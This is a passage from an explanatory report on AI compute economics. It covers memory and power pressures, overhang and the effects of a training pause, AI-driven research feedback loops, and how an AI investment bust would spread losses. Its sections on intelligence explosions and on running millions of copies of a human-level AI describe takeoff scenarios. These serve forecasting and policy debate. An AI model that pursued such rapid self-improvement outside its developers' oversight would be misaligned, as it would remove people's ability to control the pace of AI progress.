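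The demand growth rate is the weakest part of the exercise. It is based on the total number of tokens that Google and other providers process, which includes tokens from cheap, small models and has grown while prices fell. Demand for a large model at a fixed price has probably grown more slowly. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed, since it later estimated that capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold a year. Demand would still outgrow supply unless its true growth rate were less than half the rate used in the exercise.

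Epoch AI concludes that the price of using the largest models will rise, especially for agents that work with long contexts. It expects ordinary users to keep their access to AI by moving to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. The largest models would be used for work that justifies the cost, such as coding. Some early signs fit this forecast. Anthropic has reduced its usage limits at peak hours, and GPU rental prices rose in early 2026.

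### Phones and computers

The companies that make HBM also make the ordinary memory in phones, computers, cars and game consoles. Demand from AI pushed up memory prices for all of these industries in 2025, and this began to affect sales the following year. In April 2026 Wei said that higher memory prices had slightly weakened the PC and smartphone market, although expensive phones were still selling well. In October TSMC was still planning cautiously for 2027 because of weak demand for cheaper products.

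The market research firm IDC gave a much bleaker forecast in December, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year and again in 2027.

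Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down two-thirds from 533 million in 2025. Memory makes up a larger part of a cheap phone's cost, and people who buy cheap phones are less able to pay more. Selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price even if no other phone becomes more expensive, so the typical model's price has probably risen by less than 29%.

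TSMC's sales show the same shift towards AI. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. Smartphone revenue still grew 10% in the third quarter, so AI demand has not crowded out phone makers as a group at TSMC, and memory is the bigger problem for them.

### Electricity and household bills

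Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA projected in November 2026 that their use would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. AI facilities would then add about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous demand.

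The effect on household bills is harder to determine. A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' rates, because much of a power company's cost is for plants and lines that it has to pay for however much electricity it sells. Candidates of both parties in the 2026 US midterm elections campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

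For example, a company might have fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sell 10 terawatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 terawatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the same costs are spread over 12 terawatt-hours and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the company has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new equipment and divides that cost among all its customers, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. The charge would stay at 10 cents if the extra spending were $200 million a year.

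Much of the political argument is therefore about who should pay for the new equipment. A regulator can make the data centre cover the costs it causes, and households may then save money because the grid has another large customer. They are still at risk if the utility builds for a project that closes early or never opens, because someone still has to pay for the plants and lines. Whatever the rules on equipment, fuel costs can also rise for everyone when demand outgrows supply. Grids in several regions already face more proposed projects than they can serve, so households there are more likely to see their bills rise than fall.

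## Could chips or money make AI capability jump?

Neither extra money nor a new generation of chips has yet made AI capability jump. The supply of factories, memory and power limits how quickly developers can turn money into compute (see the previous section). A new method avoids these delays because a developer can copy software to all its chips within days.

A jump here means at least a year's ordinary AI progress within a few months. The central estimate is that effective compute grows about 15× a year, so a jump would require a gain of roughly that size within a few months.

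### More money, a better chip or a new method

Spending alone could cause a jump only if a developer took over a very large number of existing chips, because manufacturers can't make many more in a few months. The best test so far is the surge of 2023, when sales of computing power grew sixfold but the training compute of the largest models stayed close to its old trend. The extra chips went to many buyers, and developers needed time to install them.

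A government could gather chips faster than a company. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a national project with half the world's total would have had 3.3 to 5 times as much as OpenAI. On the central estimate, that equals five to seven months of progress.

A lab could also put more of its own chips into one training run. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so using all of that budget for one model would allow a run roughly ten times as large, equal to about ten months of progress. But the lab would have to stop its experiments and give up any better methods they would have produced.

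New chips have brought steadier gains. Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled computing power per dollar. That gain equaled about three months of progress and took about a year and a half to reach buyers.

Even a far better chip would raise the world's total computing power gradually. Suppose a new chip were ten times as fast as the old ones, and factories switched to it at once without making any more chips than before. If the total started at 100, it would reach about 180 after a month, compared with 108 without the new chip, and 1,600 after a year, compared with 250. Recent custom chips, including Jalapeño, offer much less than a tenfold gain. Google's first TPU offered more, but it could only run trained networks, so it did not directly lead to larger training runs.

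The closest thing to a recent jump in AI capability came from a method, the one used in the reasoning models of 2024. The one-time rise that came with these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) equaled nearly ten months of progress at the earlier pace, but only about four months at the faster recent pace.

### What is an overhang?

People who expect a jump often say it would come from an overhang, meaning chips or money that developers could quickly use to scale up AI but have not used yet. Writers disagree about which unused resources count as an overhang.

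In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which, by the time programmers create software as capable as a person, enough computers already exist to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a related definition, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. In debates about pausing AI, "overhang" usually means the extra compute that would build up while a rule restricted training runs.

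*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the author's friends defined the term in several different ways. The most common definition was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post calls this definition useless because, with good enough methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware. It suggests measuring an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but recommends that people avoid the term or define it each time they use it.

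The kind of overhang Bostrom describes arises partly because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, so the same compute would produce 2.5 quadrillion tokens. If the run took 100 days, its chips could write 25 trillion tokens a day. Meta's staff each use about a million output tokens a day, so the chips could serve 25 million people at that rate. Even at a tenth of that output, they could serve 2.5 million.

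*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the same point about future AI. A lab that had just trained a system as capable as its own researchers could use the training chips to run a very large number of copies of it. Once a model was good enough to do the work, this jump would require no new chips or money.

### What would a two-year halt leave behind?

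Suppose governments banned any training run larger than today's for two years, then lifted the ban all at once. Without the ban, the largest runs would have grown 5× a year, or 25-fold over the two years.

If a developer's chip budget stayed the same, better price-performance would let it buy 2.2 times as much compute after the two-year ban (1.49 × 1.49), which is about half a year of growth on the old trend. If the chip capacity available for training instead grew 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, the first new training run could be 6.25 times as large, which is a little over a year of growth.

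Researchers might also keep improving methods on smaller runs during the halt. The last two rows of the table show how the result would compare with the 15× yearly trend in effective compute if methods improved 3× a year in that time.

| What improves during the halt | Gain available at the end | Months of the old trend recovered | Months still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 2.2× compute | 6 | 18 |
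| Chip capacity | 6.25× compute | 14 | 10 |
| Price-performance and methods | 20× effective compute | 13 | 11 |
| Chip capacity and methods | 56× effective compute | 18 | 6 |

In all four cases, the halt leaves AI behind where it would have been. But in three of them, developers could make more than a year's progress as soon as they finished one large training run. The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because many improvements in method help only in large runs, which the ban would prevent.

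### Would moving early prevent a jump?

Some people have cited overhang as a reason for developing AI sooner. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, would be safer than a sudden one. A passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* adds that developing AGI soon would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The argument is that if AGI arrives while chips are scarce, nobody can suddenly run it on an enormous scale.

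The argument is strongest if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do. That was more plausible when Nvidia sold most of its GPUs to gamers. Since ChatGPT's release, demand for AI has paid for much of the growth in chip supply, so moving early also increases the number of chips available later.

OpenAI has itself helped increase the supply of chips. According to a later note in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the company secured up to $1.5 trillion of compute deals in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the build-out as evidence that Altman's overhang argument was an excuse. His motives are hard to judge from outside, but the spending is difficult to reconcile with a plan to keep chips scarce.

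Readers of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* also objected that if AGI arrived early, companies would have spent far less on compute than they could, leaving a large overhang of unspent money. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 supports this objection, since AGI in 2025 would have come before that increase.

If Anyone Builds It also argues that intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual, but far too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might likewise find more efficient methods, and thousands of copies could then run on the same chips. We can't tell from the analogy where such a threshold lies, but it shows why a shortage of chips might protect us only briefly.

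### Do technologies catch up after a pause?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for historical cases of catch-up growth. In such cases, an outside event stopped a technology's progress, its main input kept improving, and progress then returned quickly to its old trend. He checked several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies, and found no good example.

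The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people put much money into breaking the record, so people might have adopted jet engines sooner for a more important technology.

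Fibre-optic cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but the pause occurred because the next generation of cable needed three separate technical advances to work together. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. These cases are better evidence about jumps from new methods than about what happens after a ban.

The LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* covered navies between the world wars. The US navy may have followed a somewhat similar pattern, but the other great powers' navies did not. A navy's total tonnage also depends more on how much its country fears war than on the state of shipbuilding.

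Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later.
- A ban drives away investors and staff, who may not return quickly when it ends.
- The input may improve more slowly once one of its main customers stops growing.

The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most technologies never had an outside halt while their main input kept improving, so they can't be used to test the idea. The land speed record did have such a halt, and it partly caught up afterward.

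A ban's effect on chip demand also depends on what it covers. If it applied only to the largest training runs, cloud companies would still need chips to serve users, and labs would still need them for experiments, so chip supply would probably keep growing. It would grow more slowly, though, if customers had been buying partly because they expected better models.

A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from most technologies because its bottleneck may be compute. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas compute would keep getting cheaper. The objection is strong if larger training runs account for most of AI's progress, but estimates of compute's share in an earlier section range from 41% to 78%.

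Zach Stein-Perlman set out what the dispute turns on in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023):

- **Catching up:** Could a lab that paused return to the old trend, or would it only resume growing at the old rate? One test is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been in 2018. If methods improve 3× a year, the same compute would have been worth only 1/243 as much as it was five years later.
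- **Ending the rule:** Would a government lift the limit suddenly or gradually, and could developers evade it? A limit that rises a little each year would leave less room for a jump than one that ends overnight.
- **Feedback:** How much does AI progress itself speed up AI, by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and helping with their work? A pause interrupts all of these, so full catch-up is less likely.
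- **Harm:** How much worse is it to get two years' progress at once than over two years? If safety researchers learn most from the newest models, a late jump would leave them less time to use what they learn.

Stein-Perlman thinks catch-up would be partial. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that a lab learns from each large run how to do the next. The current proposals to slow AI development would therefore carry different risks of a jump depending on how they end.

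### Could AI speed up its own development?

A new method could also come from AI systems themselves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops in which better AI helps to build better AI. The table gives the paper's rough estimates for each loop operating alone. The last column shows how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

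| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to produce enough new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold |

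These odds apply once AI can do all the work in a loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and labs can easily record how their staff do it. Chip research depends more on knowledge that engineers pass on in person, and chip production needs capable robots.

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each doubling of research effort improves software efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice as many copies do twice as much work. If doubling research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If it produces only 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress slows down. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, but its range is 0.4 to 3.6, so progress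 could either speed up or slow down.

The delays make a jump within hours or days very unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the software loop would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and might fit as many as ten. Training times may now slow the loop further, because the largest runs take about seven and a half months on the current trend, rather than the three months Davidson and colleagues assumed. Labs can update a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, but the gains from such updates eventually diminish.

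The software loop could also start quickly and then stall. In one of their scenarios, software efficiency improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and further gains require better chips and new factories. The supply limits described in the last section would then determine the pace of progress again.

### How much does AI speed up chip design?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the most prominent recent test of AI in chip design. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. The company believes this was the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind, and partly credits its own models.

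Shan and colleagues report a longer schedule. They say design work began in mid-2024 and the chip reached tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI started hiring the team. The two schedules probably start from different points, and Shan and colleagues still call 16 months extremely fast.

The time after tape-out matters more for the supply of compute. Axios reports that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026, and factories will make most of the chips towards the end of 2027. Going from hiring the team to large-scale production therefore takes about 41 months. If AI had halved the 16 months before tape-out, it would have shortened the whole process by only a fifth.

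According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says AI also improved the chip's design, reducing the area of its matrix multipliers by 10% and of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8%. If those circuits filled half the chip, this would free about 5% of its area. That gain is useful but small compared with the usual improvement between chip generations.

The gains in programming the chip were larger. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. The company can use such improvements within days, without waiting for a factory, so this part of the work is more like the software loop.

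OpenAI has not shown how long the same team would have taken without AI. An older dispute at Google shows how hard that comparison can be. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. They found its layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, and Google has used it on several generations of TPU.

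Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues tried to reproduce the result in 2023 and found that older automated methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the test had skipped training AlphaChip on earlier chips and had used far less compute. *Nature* investigated, kept the paper and published an addendum in 2024. Google's use of the system suggests that its engineers find it helpful, but outsiders can't repeat the TPU comparison because Google keeps those designs secret. Arranging the blocks is only one step in making a chip, so even a large time saving there would do little to shorten the wait for new hardware.

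### How much AI research does AI do?

AI does a growing share of the software work at frontier labs. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available figures up to September 2026. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its October filing, Anthropic reported a larger increase, more than 45-fold, in daily code contributed per engineer for the third quarter. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

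These figures don't measure research progress directly. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and more code doesn't always mean better code. AI is much stronger at some parts of research than others. In recent tests by the labs, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to improve a program's performance, but the models often failed at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues used such evidence to estimate whether the software loop can sustain itself. Their condition comes down to multiplying three numbers:

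**loop strength = return on research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold increase in effective compute**

An e-fold increase means multiplying by about 2.72. If the loop strength is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. The return on research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they set it at 1 because both seem to have tripled each year. They put the final term at 6.5 points, so each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for progress to keep accelerating. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, which gives a loop strength of 0.59.

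That suggests the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the result depends heavily on numbers that researchers still dispute. If methods improve 10× a year instead of 3×, and nothing else changes, the strength rises to 1.2. The comparison of Meta's models in an earlier section implies only about 4 ECI points per e-fold increase, which would lower the strength to 0.36. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed now that labs run so many coding models, which would also lower the result. The 9% figure seems to be rising.

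Even a loop strength above 1 might bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The whole run still costs about half as much as before, because the other step hasn't become cheaper. Progress then slows until AI can improve that step too. A spurt could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at optimising code but not at most other jobs.

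### Would experiments run short of chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a lab with millions of AI researchers might still have to wait for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well research labour can replace compute. They use a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

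**research effort = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

where K is compute for research, L is labour and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. When σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
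|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 100-fold | 30× | 2.0× |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550× | 2.0× |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labs can easily substitute one for the other.

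A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which have become more expensive as those models have grown. This version's estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

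The evidence is too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 yearly observations and some pay and compute figures that are partly guesses. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests the opposite, since final training runs took only a small part of its R&D compute budget. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in it over time could badly distort the result, especially in the version based on large experiments.

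Other models of the software loop don't resolve the problem. Tadepalli examines when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so a favourable result from this model doesn't show that the loop would keep going.

AI researchers could ease the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size run would use. AI that got the same information from tests a tenth as large could run ten times as many on the same chips. Some ideas would still need large runs to show their full value, as the transformer did.

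## Could the boom end in a bust, and what would a bust do?

Running more experiments takes more chips, and the companies that buy most of the world's AI chips now have little spare cash to pay for them. If lenders and shareholders stopped covering the shortfall, spending could fall sharply, which would be a bust. A fall in share prices could lead to a bust but would not be one by itself.

The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion of market value in the six weeks after October 6, 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*. They regained about $3 trillion in one day, when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day because investors feared that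 the Democrats' midterm victories would slow data-centre construction. Because the fall in share prices had several causes, it is weak evidence about whether AI will be profitable.

Companies' spending plans were still rising. Google and Amazon both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Platformonomics predicts that the four biggest spenders will probably reach $1 trillion combined.

### Cash in and cash out

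Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending. For Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together, it fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, Chittum reports. Google's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and a stock of TPUs for sale. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Oracle's was also negative, at −$5.4 billion, after its capital spending more than tripled.

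These five companies have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started yet, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year ago. The total can't be compared directly with one year's cash flow, because some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer devices. But the commitments make a retreat harder, because a company that cuts next year's budget still owes rent on the buildings it has agreed to lease.

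OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has no older business to support it. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), and it isn't the same as cash spent.

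OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, but its total loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. If each extra dollar of revenue kept bringing $1.24 of extra costs, the loss per dollar would keep shrinking, but the company would never break even. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target.

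Investors have not abandoned OpenAI. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

### How much revenue would pay for a year's spending?

The four biggest spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, based on the midpoints of their guidance. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending this way, they will spend about $475 billion on equipment and $255 billion on data centres.

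The revenue they need each year to earn a return on that money is

**yearly revenue = [E × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + B × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵐ)] ÷ margin**

where E is the cost of the equipment, n its lifetime in years, B the cost of the buildings, m their lifetime and r the yearly return that investors want. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment and buildings. The table assumes that buildings last 20 years.

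| Life of chips and servers | Cost only, 60% margin ($bn a year) | 10% return, 60% margin ($bn a year) | 10% return, 40% margin ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 153 | 232 | 347 |
| 4 years | 219 | 300 | 449 |
| 3 years | 285 | 368 | 552 |

A 60% margin before equipment costs is plausible, since AWS keeps 39% of its revenue after paying for equipment. At that margin, and with chips that last four years, recovering the 2026 budget would take about $300 billion of extra revenue a year.

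Chip lifetimes are harder to settle. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically trains its last frontier model 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. It can still earn money afterwards by serving users or training smaller models, so Google's six years may prove right. But it has to compete with newer chips. One released four years later does about three times as much work per dollar on the long-run trend, or five times at the faster rate since 2023, so the old chip's owner can charge full price only while chips are scarce.

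Revenue has roughly kept up so far. By the same calculation, the $416 billion spent in 2025 requires about $170 billion a year in additional revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, sales at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were running about $157 billion a year higher than twelve months earlier. The 2026 budget is 75% larger than the 2025 one, so the next increase in revenue has to be about 75% larger too.

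The comparison is rough in both directions. Meta earns its return through advertising and Amazon's budget includes warehouses, so cloud sales don't have to cover all the spending. But some of the cloud companies' new revenue comes from AI labs that are spending their investors' money, including OpenAI, which was losing the equivalent of $44 billion a year.

### The case that revenue will catch up

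If the four companies held their spending at $730 billion a year for four years, by the end they would need about $1.2 trillion more in yearly revenue than they have now. If all of it came through the three big cloud businesses, which together sell about $440 billion a year, those businesses would have to grow 39% a year. AWS is already growing at that rate and the other two are growing faster, so the budgets are less unreasonable than they look. If spending rose to $1 trillion a year and stayed there, the required growth would be about 47% a year.

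Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from today's $184 billion would take about five years at 40% annual growth, or ten at 18%. Jassy has an incentive to sound optimistic to shareholders, but AWS's data centres are full and its margins have been rising.

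Anthropic's results are better evidence than any forecast, because they show that a frontier lab can come close to breaking even. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, and a margin of positive 15% by its own adjusted measure. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the revenue gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

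The cost per answer may also keep falling. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says it could then be profitable once sales are large enough. But competition can force companies to pass such savings on to customers. Dina reports that OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter partly through what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts.

Lenders should worry about how much growth the plans require and for how long. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Even the lower rate would be more than enough if it lasted, but a few flat quarters like OpenAI's autumn would leave the industry paying for data centres it had ordered for customers it did not yet have.

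### Who lends the money, and who would lose it?

Cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of profits. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over the next five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

The simplest method is to sell bonds. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the big cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of them in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Wider counts of AI-related debt range from $599 billion to more than $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). If demand for AI falls short, a company still has to repay its bonds, so its shareholders lose first.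 Google's lenders are fairly safe, because Google can repay them with revenue from search and advertising. Oracle, which raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, has less income from other businesses to repay its lenders.

Companies can also have someone else borrow. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors provide the other 80%, or about $33 billion, and Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. The project company owes the debt, so most of it stays off Meta's balance sheet. In Louisiana, Meta can leave after an initial four-year lease, but it has promised the investors a capped payment if the site is then worth less than an agreed amount. The investors bear any loss above the cap.

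Chip suppliers also finance their own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter wasn't binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round.

An investment like this exposes a chip company to several losses at once. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, and it holds $10 billion of the lab's shares. If the lab fails, Nvidia has lost only $2.5 billion in cash. But it also has to write off the shares, it loses a customer just as other labs are cutting their orders, and it has to compete with the failed lab's used chips when selling new ones.

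Broadcom's financing arrangement with Apollo and Blackstone puts more of the risk on lenders. CRN reports that the first $35 billion is for a single gigawatt for Anthropic. At that price, the 20 gigawatts planned for OpenAI and Anthropic would cost $700 billion. Broadcom can sell its chips without waiting for Anthropic to earn the money, while the lenders depend on Anthropic's payments for years. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would be left with TPUs, which would be harder to sell than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies know how to use TPUs. Broadcom would lose future orders, and it would also share the loss on any debt it had guaranteed.

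郑 reports that Oracle wants suppliers to wait for payment and customers to pay in advance. Suppliers who wait are lending to Oracle, and customers who prepay take the risk that Oracle delivers late or not at all.

### How would losses spread?

The Bank of England estimates that the cloud companies' debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities total slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies would lose the full amount of these obligations only if everything they had promised to buy turned out to be worthless.

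The Bank of England is more concerned about how the obligations connect. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A disappointing year at one lab could reduce the value of its investors' shares, the rent its landlords receive and the orders its chip suppliers book, and the same cloud company may be investor, landlord and chip supplier. Guarantees make it hard for outsiders to see who would end up paying.

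The Bank also describes how the trouble could spread beyond the technology industry. When shares fall, investment funds that borrowed to buy them have to sell other assets, including government bonds, which raises borrowing costs for everyone. In November some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made share prices fall further. The damage to other markets was limited, and the Bank judges that British banks have been resilient. It warns about what a larger shock might do but does not predict one.

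A small example came on December 4, when Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years after news of OpenAI's flat revenue, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave also fell sharply, Xinhua reports. Nvidia fell 7.8%, though it had other problems that day, including reports that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Investors treated the trouble as specific to AI rather than affecting the whole economy. Most shares outside technology rose, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), helped by a weak jobs report that lowered expectations for interest rates.

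A bust would still hurt the US economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about nine-tenths of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much US growth depended on this investment, because much of the equipment is imported and adds to other countries' output.

The amount that investment adds to growth each year depends on how much it rises, not on its level. The four companies' spending is rising by about $314 billion in 2026, which is about 1% of US output of roughly $32 trillion. If half of that increase goes on imports, the rest adds about half a percentage point to growth. If the companies spent the same amount again in 2027, that contribution would fall to zero. If they cut spending by a third, the cut would subtract about 0.4 percentage points from growth.

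Falling share prices could do more harm. By a common rule of thumb, people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans owned all the shares, a lasting loss of $8 trillion would therefore reduce their spending by $240 billion a year, or about 0.75% of US output. The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so a bust would probably offset some of the damage by making borrowing cheaper for homebuyers and other businesses.

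### The Lisp machine bust of 1987

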